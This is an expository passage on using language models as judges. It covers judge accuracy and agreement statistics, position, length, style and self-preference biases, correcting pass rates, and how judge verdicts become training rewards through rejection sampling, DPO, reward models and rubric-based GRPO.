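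Experts write the criteria in some fields, including health, where they know which omissions are dangerous. But writing a rubric for every training prompt would take them a long time, so developers often have a model do it. Liu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b each user's instruction and the general grading rules, and asked for a numbered list of criteria. The same model was also the gold judge, whose judgments set the standard for the other judges. With these rubrics, an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 41.7 to 60.9, while a trained judge's rose only from 87.8 to 89.7. Some of the gain may come from giving the judge the gold judge's own criteria.

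*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that a model may recognise an acceptable answer when it reads one but omit it when asked to list every acceptable answer. A rubric written by a model can therefore penalise a good answer that the same model would have accepted without the rubric.

### Is judging easier than answering?

The case for using judges in training depends partly on the idea that a model can recognise a better answer than it can write. One reason to expect this is that checking a solution can take much less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The other reason, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) takes from research on human memory, is that recognising a fact is different from recalling it, as when someone can pick a name from a list but couldn't have produced it.

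Evidence is mixed on whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. The models consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing the solutions. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so this is a weak test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that on two popular benchmarks, judging an answer without a reference answer was almost as hard as producing one.

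In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges, and found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. On hard problems, a judge's own solution is more often wrong, so the judge rejects correct answers. In the hard set, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of wrong rejections.

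Wrong answers from strong models were harder to catch. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while a strong model can build a consistent and convincing solution on an early mistake. This is a problem for training, because as a model improves, its remaining errors may become harder to detect.

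Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the idea into a formula. They assume that a judge with no reference solves the question itself and approves an answer only if it matches its own. Suppose there are k possible answers, and the judge is right with probability c and otherwise equally likely to choose any wrong answer. The probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

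AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

With four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time gets an AUC of 0.8. A judge that is right 25% of the time, no better than guessing, gets 0.5.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the judge and the policy don't tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge approves wrong answers at a rate ρ, the AUC is ½(1 + c − ρ). Kim and colleagues found a 60% rate of matching errors on Helm. At that rate, a judge that is right 30% of the time would approve 0.7 × 60% = 42% of wrong answers. Its AUC would be 0.44, which is worse than chance, even though it would answer the questions slightly better than chance.

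In Chen and colleagues' tests, judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but gave a usable signal on factual questions and graduate-level science. The model applies only to questions with a single right answer and no rubric or supporting evidence. A judge that can't solve a physics problem may still notice wrong units, and one that doesn't know the tenancy rules can still check whether a tenant's letter gives a date.

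Having the judge write its own solution first can make its grading more reliable, depending on the judge's ability. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested this on programming problems and found that every judge that could solve the task became more reliable, while a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that couldn't solve it became less reliable. Arena-Hard's template requires this step for technical queries but omits it for creative writing, where the judge's own story would be a poor standard for grading another.

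## How accurate and how biased are model judges?

A model judge needs testing before anyone relies on its verdicts. Researchers compare its verdicts with people's, or test it on answers they already know to be right or wrong. Either method gives an error rate and can also reveal bias, meaning errors that consistently favour some answers over others.

### Agreement with people

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can mislead because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

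κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same verdicts in random order. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a model judge and a lawyer each check 100 replies to tenants, each pass 90 of them, and agree on 86. By chance, both would pass a reply 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time, so the chance agreement pₑ is 82%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, much lower than the raw agreement of 86%.

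The best-known figures on agreement between model judges and people come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so GPT-4's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

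*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement with a one-in-three chance of agreeing by luck would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which probably explains most of the gap.

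The best of the 21, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of 0.51, about the same as the rough figure for GPT-4 three years earlier. Judges improved a lot on other tests in that time, so disagreement among the human voters probably limits the score here. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first reply in every pair. Two people chosen at random would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite would agree with a random person 80% of the time, the highest rate any judge could reach. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did, without being more accurate than a careful person.

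Human annotators often disagree this much. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of open models, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs (kappa 0.48).

Agreement also depends on which pairs the test includes. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality and almost always when one was far better. A test with many lopsided pairs will therefore show high agreement for any judge.

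Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, because they can value the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict found the other more insightful. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy (64.2%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%), where a disagreement usually means one judge is wrong.

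### Tests with a right answer

People can also agree on a wrong judgment, especially about long mathematical or technical answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids human votes by using difficult questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This produced 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The same model wrote both answers, so a judge gets little help from differences in style.

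A judge sees each JudgeBench pair in both orders and gets no credit if it picks a different answer each time. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best judge in the original tests, the reasoning model o3-mini, scored 80.9%. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o did somewhat better than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as only slightly better than random guessing.

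The pairs are hardest to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a second set made from its own answers. This is a risk for training set-ups in which a model judges its own attempts, because its verdicts are least reliable on the questions it answers inconsistently.

Scores have since risen sharply. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right answer 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones because each judge gave only one verdict per pair, which is an easier test. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on it. The percentages also seem to leave out ties or unusable verdicts, since the top two models' kappas correspond to accuracies of about 92% and 94%. Cao and colleagues tested a more recent model, Kimi K3, on a sample of JudgeBench pairs, and it scored 93.5%.

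The table gives kappas for some of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, JudgeBench measures whether the judge finds the correct answer, and RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
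| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore match people's preferences about as well as any other and still be poor at finding mistakes. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might judge better in normal use.

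RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 cases have one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing gives 25% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), the best judge scored 85.0%, and a reward model with only eight billion parameters scored 84.1%. Cao and colleagues report 94.4% for Kimi K3, but this may not mean it is a better judge, because they tested it on pairs of answers, where guessing gives 50%. A judge that beats each of three worse answers 94.4% of the time, independently, would pick the best of four 0.944³ = 84% of the time.

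A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good results in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, reports that a reward model's accuracy on it strongly predicts how well the model picks the best of several finished answers. The paper also reports that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

Newer tests cover longer and messier tasks. *RankJudge* (2026) has judges compare whole conversations, one of which contains a deliberate flaw, and found very large differences among 21 recent judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on sequences of software actions. Without a reference solution, judges agreed with the correct verdict 77% to 82% of the time on hard tasks, however capable they were. Adding the reference lowered agreement by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4, both strong judges,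 probably because they followed it too closely.

### Position

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. Its cause is uncertain, but Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the way language models process text from left to right.

Researchers can test whether the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict by swapping them and asking again. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, and in 75% of cases it chose whichever answer came first.

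Many current judges do much better, but not all. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge was from choosing the two positions equally often. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), so asking a judge the same question again can't reveal this bias.

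A reversed verdict could also be noise. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p, independently each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni and colleagues found that Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so noise alone can't explain the reversals. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would reverse about that often, since 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79.

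The usual correction is to ask the judge in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops position from favouring either answer but discards information. Across the four model families in Awuni and colleagues' study, the verdict reversed for 55.4% of pairs, and those comparisons became ties. In a large evaluation, putting the answers in random order also balances the bias on average, with half as many calls. The individual verdicts remain unreliable, which matters if each one is used as a reward.

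### Length and style

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Judges may learn it from preference data in which longer answers usually won. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers tended to be wordier in the Nectar dataset but less wordy in the PPE Best-of-K dataset.

Zheng and colleagues tested for bias toward longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserting a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

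Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. But the correlation pools all kinds of pairs, so it could miss a judge that overrates length only when two answers are close in quality. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all but one. It also warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide a judge's biases. For instance, if people also overrate long answers, a judge with the same bias will look accurate.

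A common way to correct for length bias is to use statistics. AlpacaEval fits a model of how the judge's choices depend on length and other factors, then estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested answers if both answers were equally long. This can also remove credit for useful detail. For example, explaining the rule on ordinary wear makes a letter better, but also longer.

Style bias is a preference for polished wording or formatting over correct content. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), RM-Bench tests for this bias directly with 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers, and the judge has to find the better content despite differences in length, format and style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the test uses deliberately inserted errors and answers restyled to look more polished. In *Skill-RM*'s comparison, the same small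 reward model that did well on RewardBench 2 had the best score, 92.8%. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scored 83.9%.

Cao and colleagues correct for style by changing how much each attribute counts. The judge still compares two answers on every attribute, but a simple formula fitted to trusted labels combines the results. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, because its style differences largely reveal the right label, but the average gain on the other 16 datasets was still 4.0 points. With 256 labels per dataset, the method also outperformed fine-tuning for all four judges tested. Its weakness is that the weights depend on the labels, so the bias would return if the labels favored polished answers.

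Text with no useful content, or text written to influence the judge, can also raise an answer's score.

### A judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and that Claude-v1 did the same by about 25%. They had too little data to tell whether this was a real bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguished self-preference, which is favouring one's own text, from self-recognition, which is being able to identify it. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it. One proposed explanation is that judges favour text they can easily predict, which includes their own.

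A model that is right more often than its competitor should prefer its own answers more often, so self-preference is not always a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used questions with checkable answers, and counted self-preference as harmful only when the judge favoured its own worse answer. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference was especially common on questions the judge had itself answered wrongly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did answer wrongly, they favoured their own answer more.

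Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this test overstates the bias. A judge that got a question wrong may not know the right answer, so it might choose any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference:

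bias = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

The control made a large difference in many cases:

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

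After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. About half of the individual results were still statistically significant, and larger models tended to show more of this bias. Some of these results rest on few questions, such as 50 for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU. For open-ended tasks, other models also decided which answer was worse, so their mistakes affect the result. Some judges therefore do favor their own answers, but much of what earlier tests measured was probably ordinary difficulty in judging.

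The simplest precaution is to use a judge that wrote neither answer. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is less certain to help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced the harmful bias. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, however, the results were inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

### Related models

Using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias if it resembles the model it grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had judges such as Gemma 2 27B grade more than 30 other models, and found that judges favour models that behave like them. This may be partly because a judge is less likely to notice a mistake that it would also make.

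Awuni and colleagues measured the effect within four families of open models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family judged answers from all four, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. Answers from a judge's own family came from a model of a different size or version, so no judge graded its own answers.

Separating bias from quality again takes some care. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins and other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave its own family slightly less than the others. Qwen therefore looks very biased and Yi unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. The fair comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

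| Family | Wins from its own judge | Wins from the other three judges | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

All four families showed the bias, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Accounting for human verdicts barely changed the result. The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, so the choice of judge could easily change such a ranking.

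Familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, the judges gave each token about twice the probability in answers from related models as in answers from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because the judges might also find good text easier to predict. The models are a few generations old, so the size of the effect in current ones is uncertain.

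A related problem, preference leakage, can occur when a developer trains a student model on one model's answers and then uses that model, or a closely related one, as the judge. The student may score well because it imitates the judge's style. *Preference Leakage* (2025) compared how each judge scored students trained on its own answers with how it scored students trained on another model's, and found that each judge favoured its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on subjective questions, which have no right answer to check against. LLM-Blender's evaluation, which used ChatGPT as the judge, carried the same risk.

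The usual correction is to choose a judge from a model family that produced neither the answers nor the training data behind them, or to balance several families on a panel. This requires knowing where that data came from, which developers often don't disclose. Comparing several unrelated judges can reveal a suspicious advantage, although judges from different companies share some errors.

### Correcting a pass rate

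If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can correct an average score without fixing the judge. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it passes 40% of a new model's answers. If θ is the true share of right answers, then

0.40 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

so θ = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 29%. Of 1,000 answers, about 286 are right and 714 are wrong. The judge passes 257 of the right ones and 143 of the wrong ones, which makes 400.

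The general formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator and which statisticians first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the judge passes, q₁ is the share of right answers it passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of answers with trusted labels, and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

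The interval matters because the correction magnifies errors. In this example, the formula divides by 0.7, so a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the estimate. For a judge that passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the formula divides by 0.1, and the same error becomes ten points.

The correction still works if the new model differs from the models in the calibration set only in how often it is right. It fails if the new model's answers are harder or easier for the judge to grade. Suppose the new model is still right 29% of the time but writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge now passes 30% of them instead of 20%. The reported pass rate rises to 47%, and the old correction gives 39%, which is ten points above the model's true accuracy.

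Such changes can be much larger. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, for example, one judge caught most of a weak model's wrong solutions but few of a stronger model's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one calibration set for two models can therefore distort the comparison between them, and that the distortion is worst when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones. A developer can avoid this by labelling a fresh sample from each model. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy's answers change after every update, so the estimated error rates can go out of date before training ends.

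## How do a judge's scores become a training signal?

Before a judge's scores can change the policy, a developer has to turn them into examples to imitate, pairs to learn from or numbers to maximise. Suppose the policy writes replies A, B, C and D to the tenant, and a judge scores them 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0. The developer could fine-tune the policy on the best replies, train it to prefer A to D, use many such preferences to train a reward model, or use the four scores directly as rewards.

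### Keeping only the best answers

The simplest method is rejection sampling. A model writes many answers, the judge grades them, and the developer discards those below a threshold. Fine-tuning then makes each remaining answer more likely, just as if a person had written it. With a threshold of 0.8, the model trains only on answers A and B, so it learns nothing from C and D, including that they were worse.

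The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this route to teach Kimi K2, a large open model, to use software tools. Its developers simulated users and tools, gave each task its own rubric, and kept only the attempts that a judge found to meet the rubric. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar method for coding agents, where passing the tests reveals little about how an agent worked. A rubric judge, which had to be good at checking but didn't have to be an expert, helped select the training examples, and the fine-tuned agents did better on held-out tasks.

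The model learns to imitate any bad answer the judge accepts, whereas rejecting a good answer only makes the dataset smaller. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 80% of all answers are good, about 5% of the accepted ones are bad. If only 20% are good, that share rises to 47%. The filter therefore works worst on hard tasks, where few answers are good and good examples are most needed.

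### Turning comparisons into preference pairs

A judge can also pick the better of two answers, and the policy can train on the pair. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023 and needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it lowers this loss:

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β again controls how close the policy stays to the starting model. Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the policy's probability of A and halving its probability of D lowers the loss to 0.63. Unlike rejection sampling, DPO uses the bad answer as well as the good one.

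The two answers don't have to come from the policy, so developers often collect them from several models. In the Tülu 3 preference data that Liu and colleagues describe, some answers came from an early version of the model being trained and others from a pool of different models. The policy's own answers contain the mistakes it makes, while a pool covers a wider range of styles and can include better answers than the policy could write. Liu and colleagues trained their judges only on answers from the pool, so that the judges would work on many models' writing.

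When the answers come from a pool of models, a judge's bias toward related models can also affect which answer wins. More of the preferred answers would then come from the judge's own family, and the policy would learn to write like that family. If one model wrote both answers, both get the same bonus, so the bias doesn't change which one wins. But if that model is also the judge, it may still miss mistakes that it tends to make itself.

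In Yuan and colleagues' 2024 work on self-rewarding language models, one model wrote the candidate answers, graded them and trained on the resulting pairs. The improved model then repeated the process. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, connect this work to newer systems that revise their grading criteria as the policy improves. They warn that when the criteria and the policy change together, the criteria can drift and errors can feed back into training.

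### Training a reward model on a judge's preferences

A third route is to train a reward model on the judge's comparisons, then use that model to score answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), replacing human labels about harm with comparisons from a judge that applied a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

The method only partly replaced human feedback, but it made the objective easier to change. If the assistant refused too many harmless questions, for example, the developers could rewrite a principle and have the model label the data again, without collecting new human comparisons. They also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it.

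A judge's uncertainty can be part of the label. If the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, the reward model fits that label best when its score for A minus its score for B is log(p / (1 − p)). This difference is 0.85 for p = 0.7 and 2.94 for p = 0.95, so the reward model learns to score the two answers closer together when the judge is less certain.

A separate reward model saves time because the judge labels each pair only once, and the faster reward model then does the scoring. At the scale of the DeepSeekMath experiment, one pass through the data needs about 9.2 million scores. But the reward model learns the judge's systematic errors and adds its own. Its scores can also become less reliable as the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the training pairs.

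The general name for this approach is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term now also covers training without a separate reward model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Using the score itself as the reward

In the fourth route, the judge grades every answer that the policy writes during training. Judges now commonly grade against a rubric. Shan and Shao treat a rubric and a constitution as the same kind of object, except that a constitution's criteria apply to all prompts and a rubric's apply to only one.

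Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts short and long rubrics on the same scale. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion and a program checks it.

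Some rubrics give faults negative weights. The formula in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) subtracts points for any faults found, then divides the result by the sum of the positive weights only. If a rubric has three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, and a weight of −1 for threatening the landlord, a letter that meets all three criteria but includes a threat scores (6 − 1)/6, or 5/6.

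A program can do some of the checking for the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge scores some criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1, but for others it only finds the relevant value in the answer for a program to check. Developers can also combine the rubric with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with half the reward from a rubric, 20% from format, 20% from citations and 10% from the use of search, so a report that fails every rubric criterion could still earn half the maximum reward.

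Grading during training takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used four machines to train each policy and another four to run its reasoning judge, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and had about 7.5 criteria per rubric, so checking each criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts per question, compared with 16 if the judge gives each answer a single score.

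### One group and one mistaken verdict

The tenant's four replies got their scores from a rubric with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The table shows which criteria each reply met and its advantage under GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with its group's average.

| Reply | Explains the rule on ordinary wear (3) | Asks for the deposit by a date (2) | Is polite (1) | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
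| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | +1.09 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 0.83 | +0.65 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| D | No | No | No | 0 | −1.53 |

The mean reward is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.38. This is the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers, as in *FairJudge* (2026). Training makes A and B more likely, C slightly less likely and D much less likely.

Now suppose D mentions "wear and tear" without explaining the rule, and the judge wrongly gives it credit for the first criterion. Its reward rises to 0.5, and all four advantages change:

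| Reply | Reward | Advantage before the mistake | Advantage after the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +1.09 | +1.35 |
| B | 0.83 | +0.65 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.96 |
| D | 0.5 | −1.53 | −0.96 |

The mistake reduces D's penalty, but it also makes training discourage C more than four times as strongly, even though C's text and reward haven't changed. The update now treats the two alike, although C explains the rule correctly and D doesn't.

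Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse but isn't the only cause. Kimi K2's training subtracts the group's mean reward without this division. In this example, the mean rises from 0.58 to 0.71, so C's reward minus the mean would still fall from −0.08 to −0.21.

The weighted sum can also lose information even when every verdict is correct. A polite letter that asks for the deposit by a date but never explains the rule scores 2 + 1 = 3 points out of 6, the same as C. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, and add that fixed weights express how important a criterion is, but not how well it separates the answers in the current group. If all four letters were polite, the politeness criterion would add the same amount to each reward and have no effect on the advantages, although the judge would still have to check it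 four times.

One method adapts a technique from educational testing. A small network takes the prompt and each criterion as input and predicts how hard the criterion is to meet and how sharply it distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The method then estimates one quality score from the pattern of verdicts, and it can skip criteria that would add little to the estimate. It assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, which may not hold for a rubric that covers both legal accuracy and tone.

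### Rewards from comparisons

A pairwise judge gives no scores, but its verdicts can still produce a reward for each answer. Liu and colleagues used the share of the group's other answers that an answer beats:

rᵢ = (number of other answers that i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. If A beats all three others, B beats two and C beats one, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These rewards depend only on who wins and not by how much, so the gap between A and B is the same size as the gap between C and D.

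One wrong comparison can change every advantage here too. If the judge mistakenly prefers D to A, A and B each have two wins, and C and D each have one. The advantages become +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, so the policy no longer learns that A is better than B or that C is better than D.

If there are no ties, the average reward in every group is exactly ½, however good or bad the answers are. The average therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing its answers with GPT-4o's. A further consequence, analysed in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), is that the policy in effect learns to beat its own current answers instead of working towards a fixed score. No change in the policy can raise the group's total reward, since win rates only move reward from one answer to another, but GRPO still updates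 the policy because it uses each answer's difference from the mean.

The main drawback is again the number of comparisons, which grows with the square of the group size. A group of 16 needs 120 comparisons, and a group of 64 needs 2,016. These numbers double if the judge sees each pair in both orders, as it does in one method that *MatrixReward* (2026) tests.

Knockout tournaments need fewer comparisons than judging every pair of answers. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tested three tournaments per question on groups of eight answers, reshuffling the answers each time. Each tournament takes 7 comparisons, so three take 21, while comparing every pair takes 28. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of comparisons, from 88.6 to 67.8 hours, so judging probably took up most of the training time. The trained policy also scored 6 points higher, even though comparing every pair gives the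 judge more chances to separate the answers. This may be because the later rounds of a tournament compare the strongest answers with each other.

*IRPM* (2026) describes an option that needs even fewer comparisons. The judge compares one reference answer from the group with each of the others, which takes 7 comparisons for a group of eight. However, the judge then determines only whether each answer is better than the reference.

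### What rubric rewards have gained

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested rubric rewards on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric from a reference answer. One medical question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric gave 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending a safe initial dose and 4 for explaining why the first dose should only partly correct the acidity. GPT-4o-mini then graded Qwen's answers.

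The comparison group trained with the same judge, which gave each answer an overall mark out of ten without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond. Both figures are relative gains. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than using the formula above to add up separate verdicts. Rubrics written for each question also worked better than one list of general criteria used for every question.

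In a smaller experiment that helps explain the gains, Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to mark answers in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
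| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric written from the reference added 12.0. Much of the benefit attributed to rubrics may therefore come from giving the judge better information, whatever its form. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat marking against a reference by only 0.3 points, though they claim it was significantly better.

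The exact weights seem to matter less than the range of criteria. In another set of runs, using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Policies trained with different judges scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% without them, and rubrics helped most when the judge was the smallest model.

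GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers both in training and in the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge rewards. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice with an answer key, so the 7% gain there is better evidence that the model itself improved.

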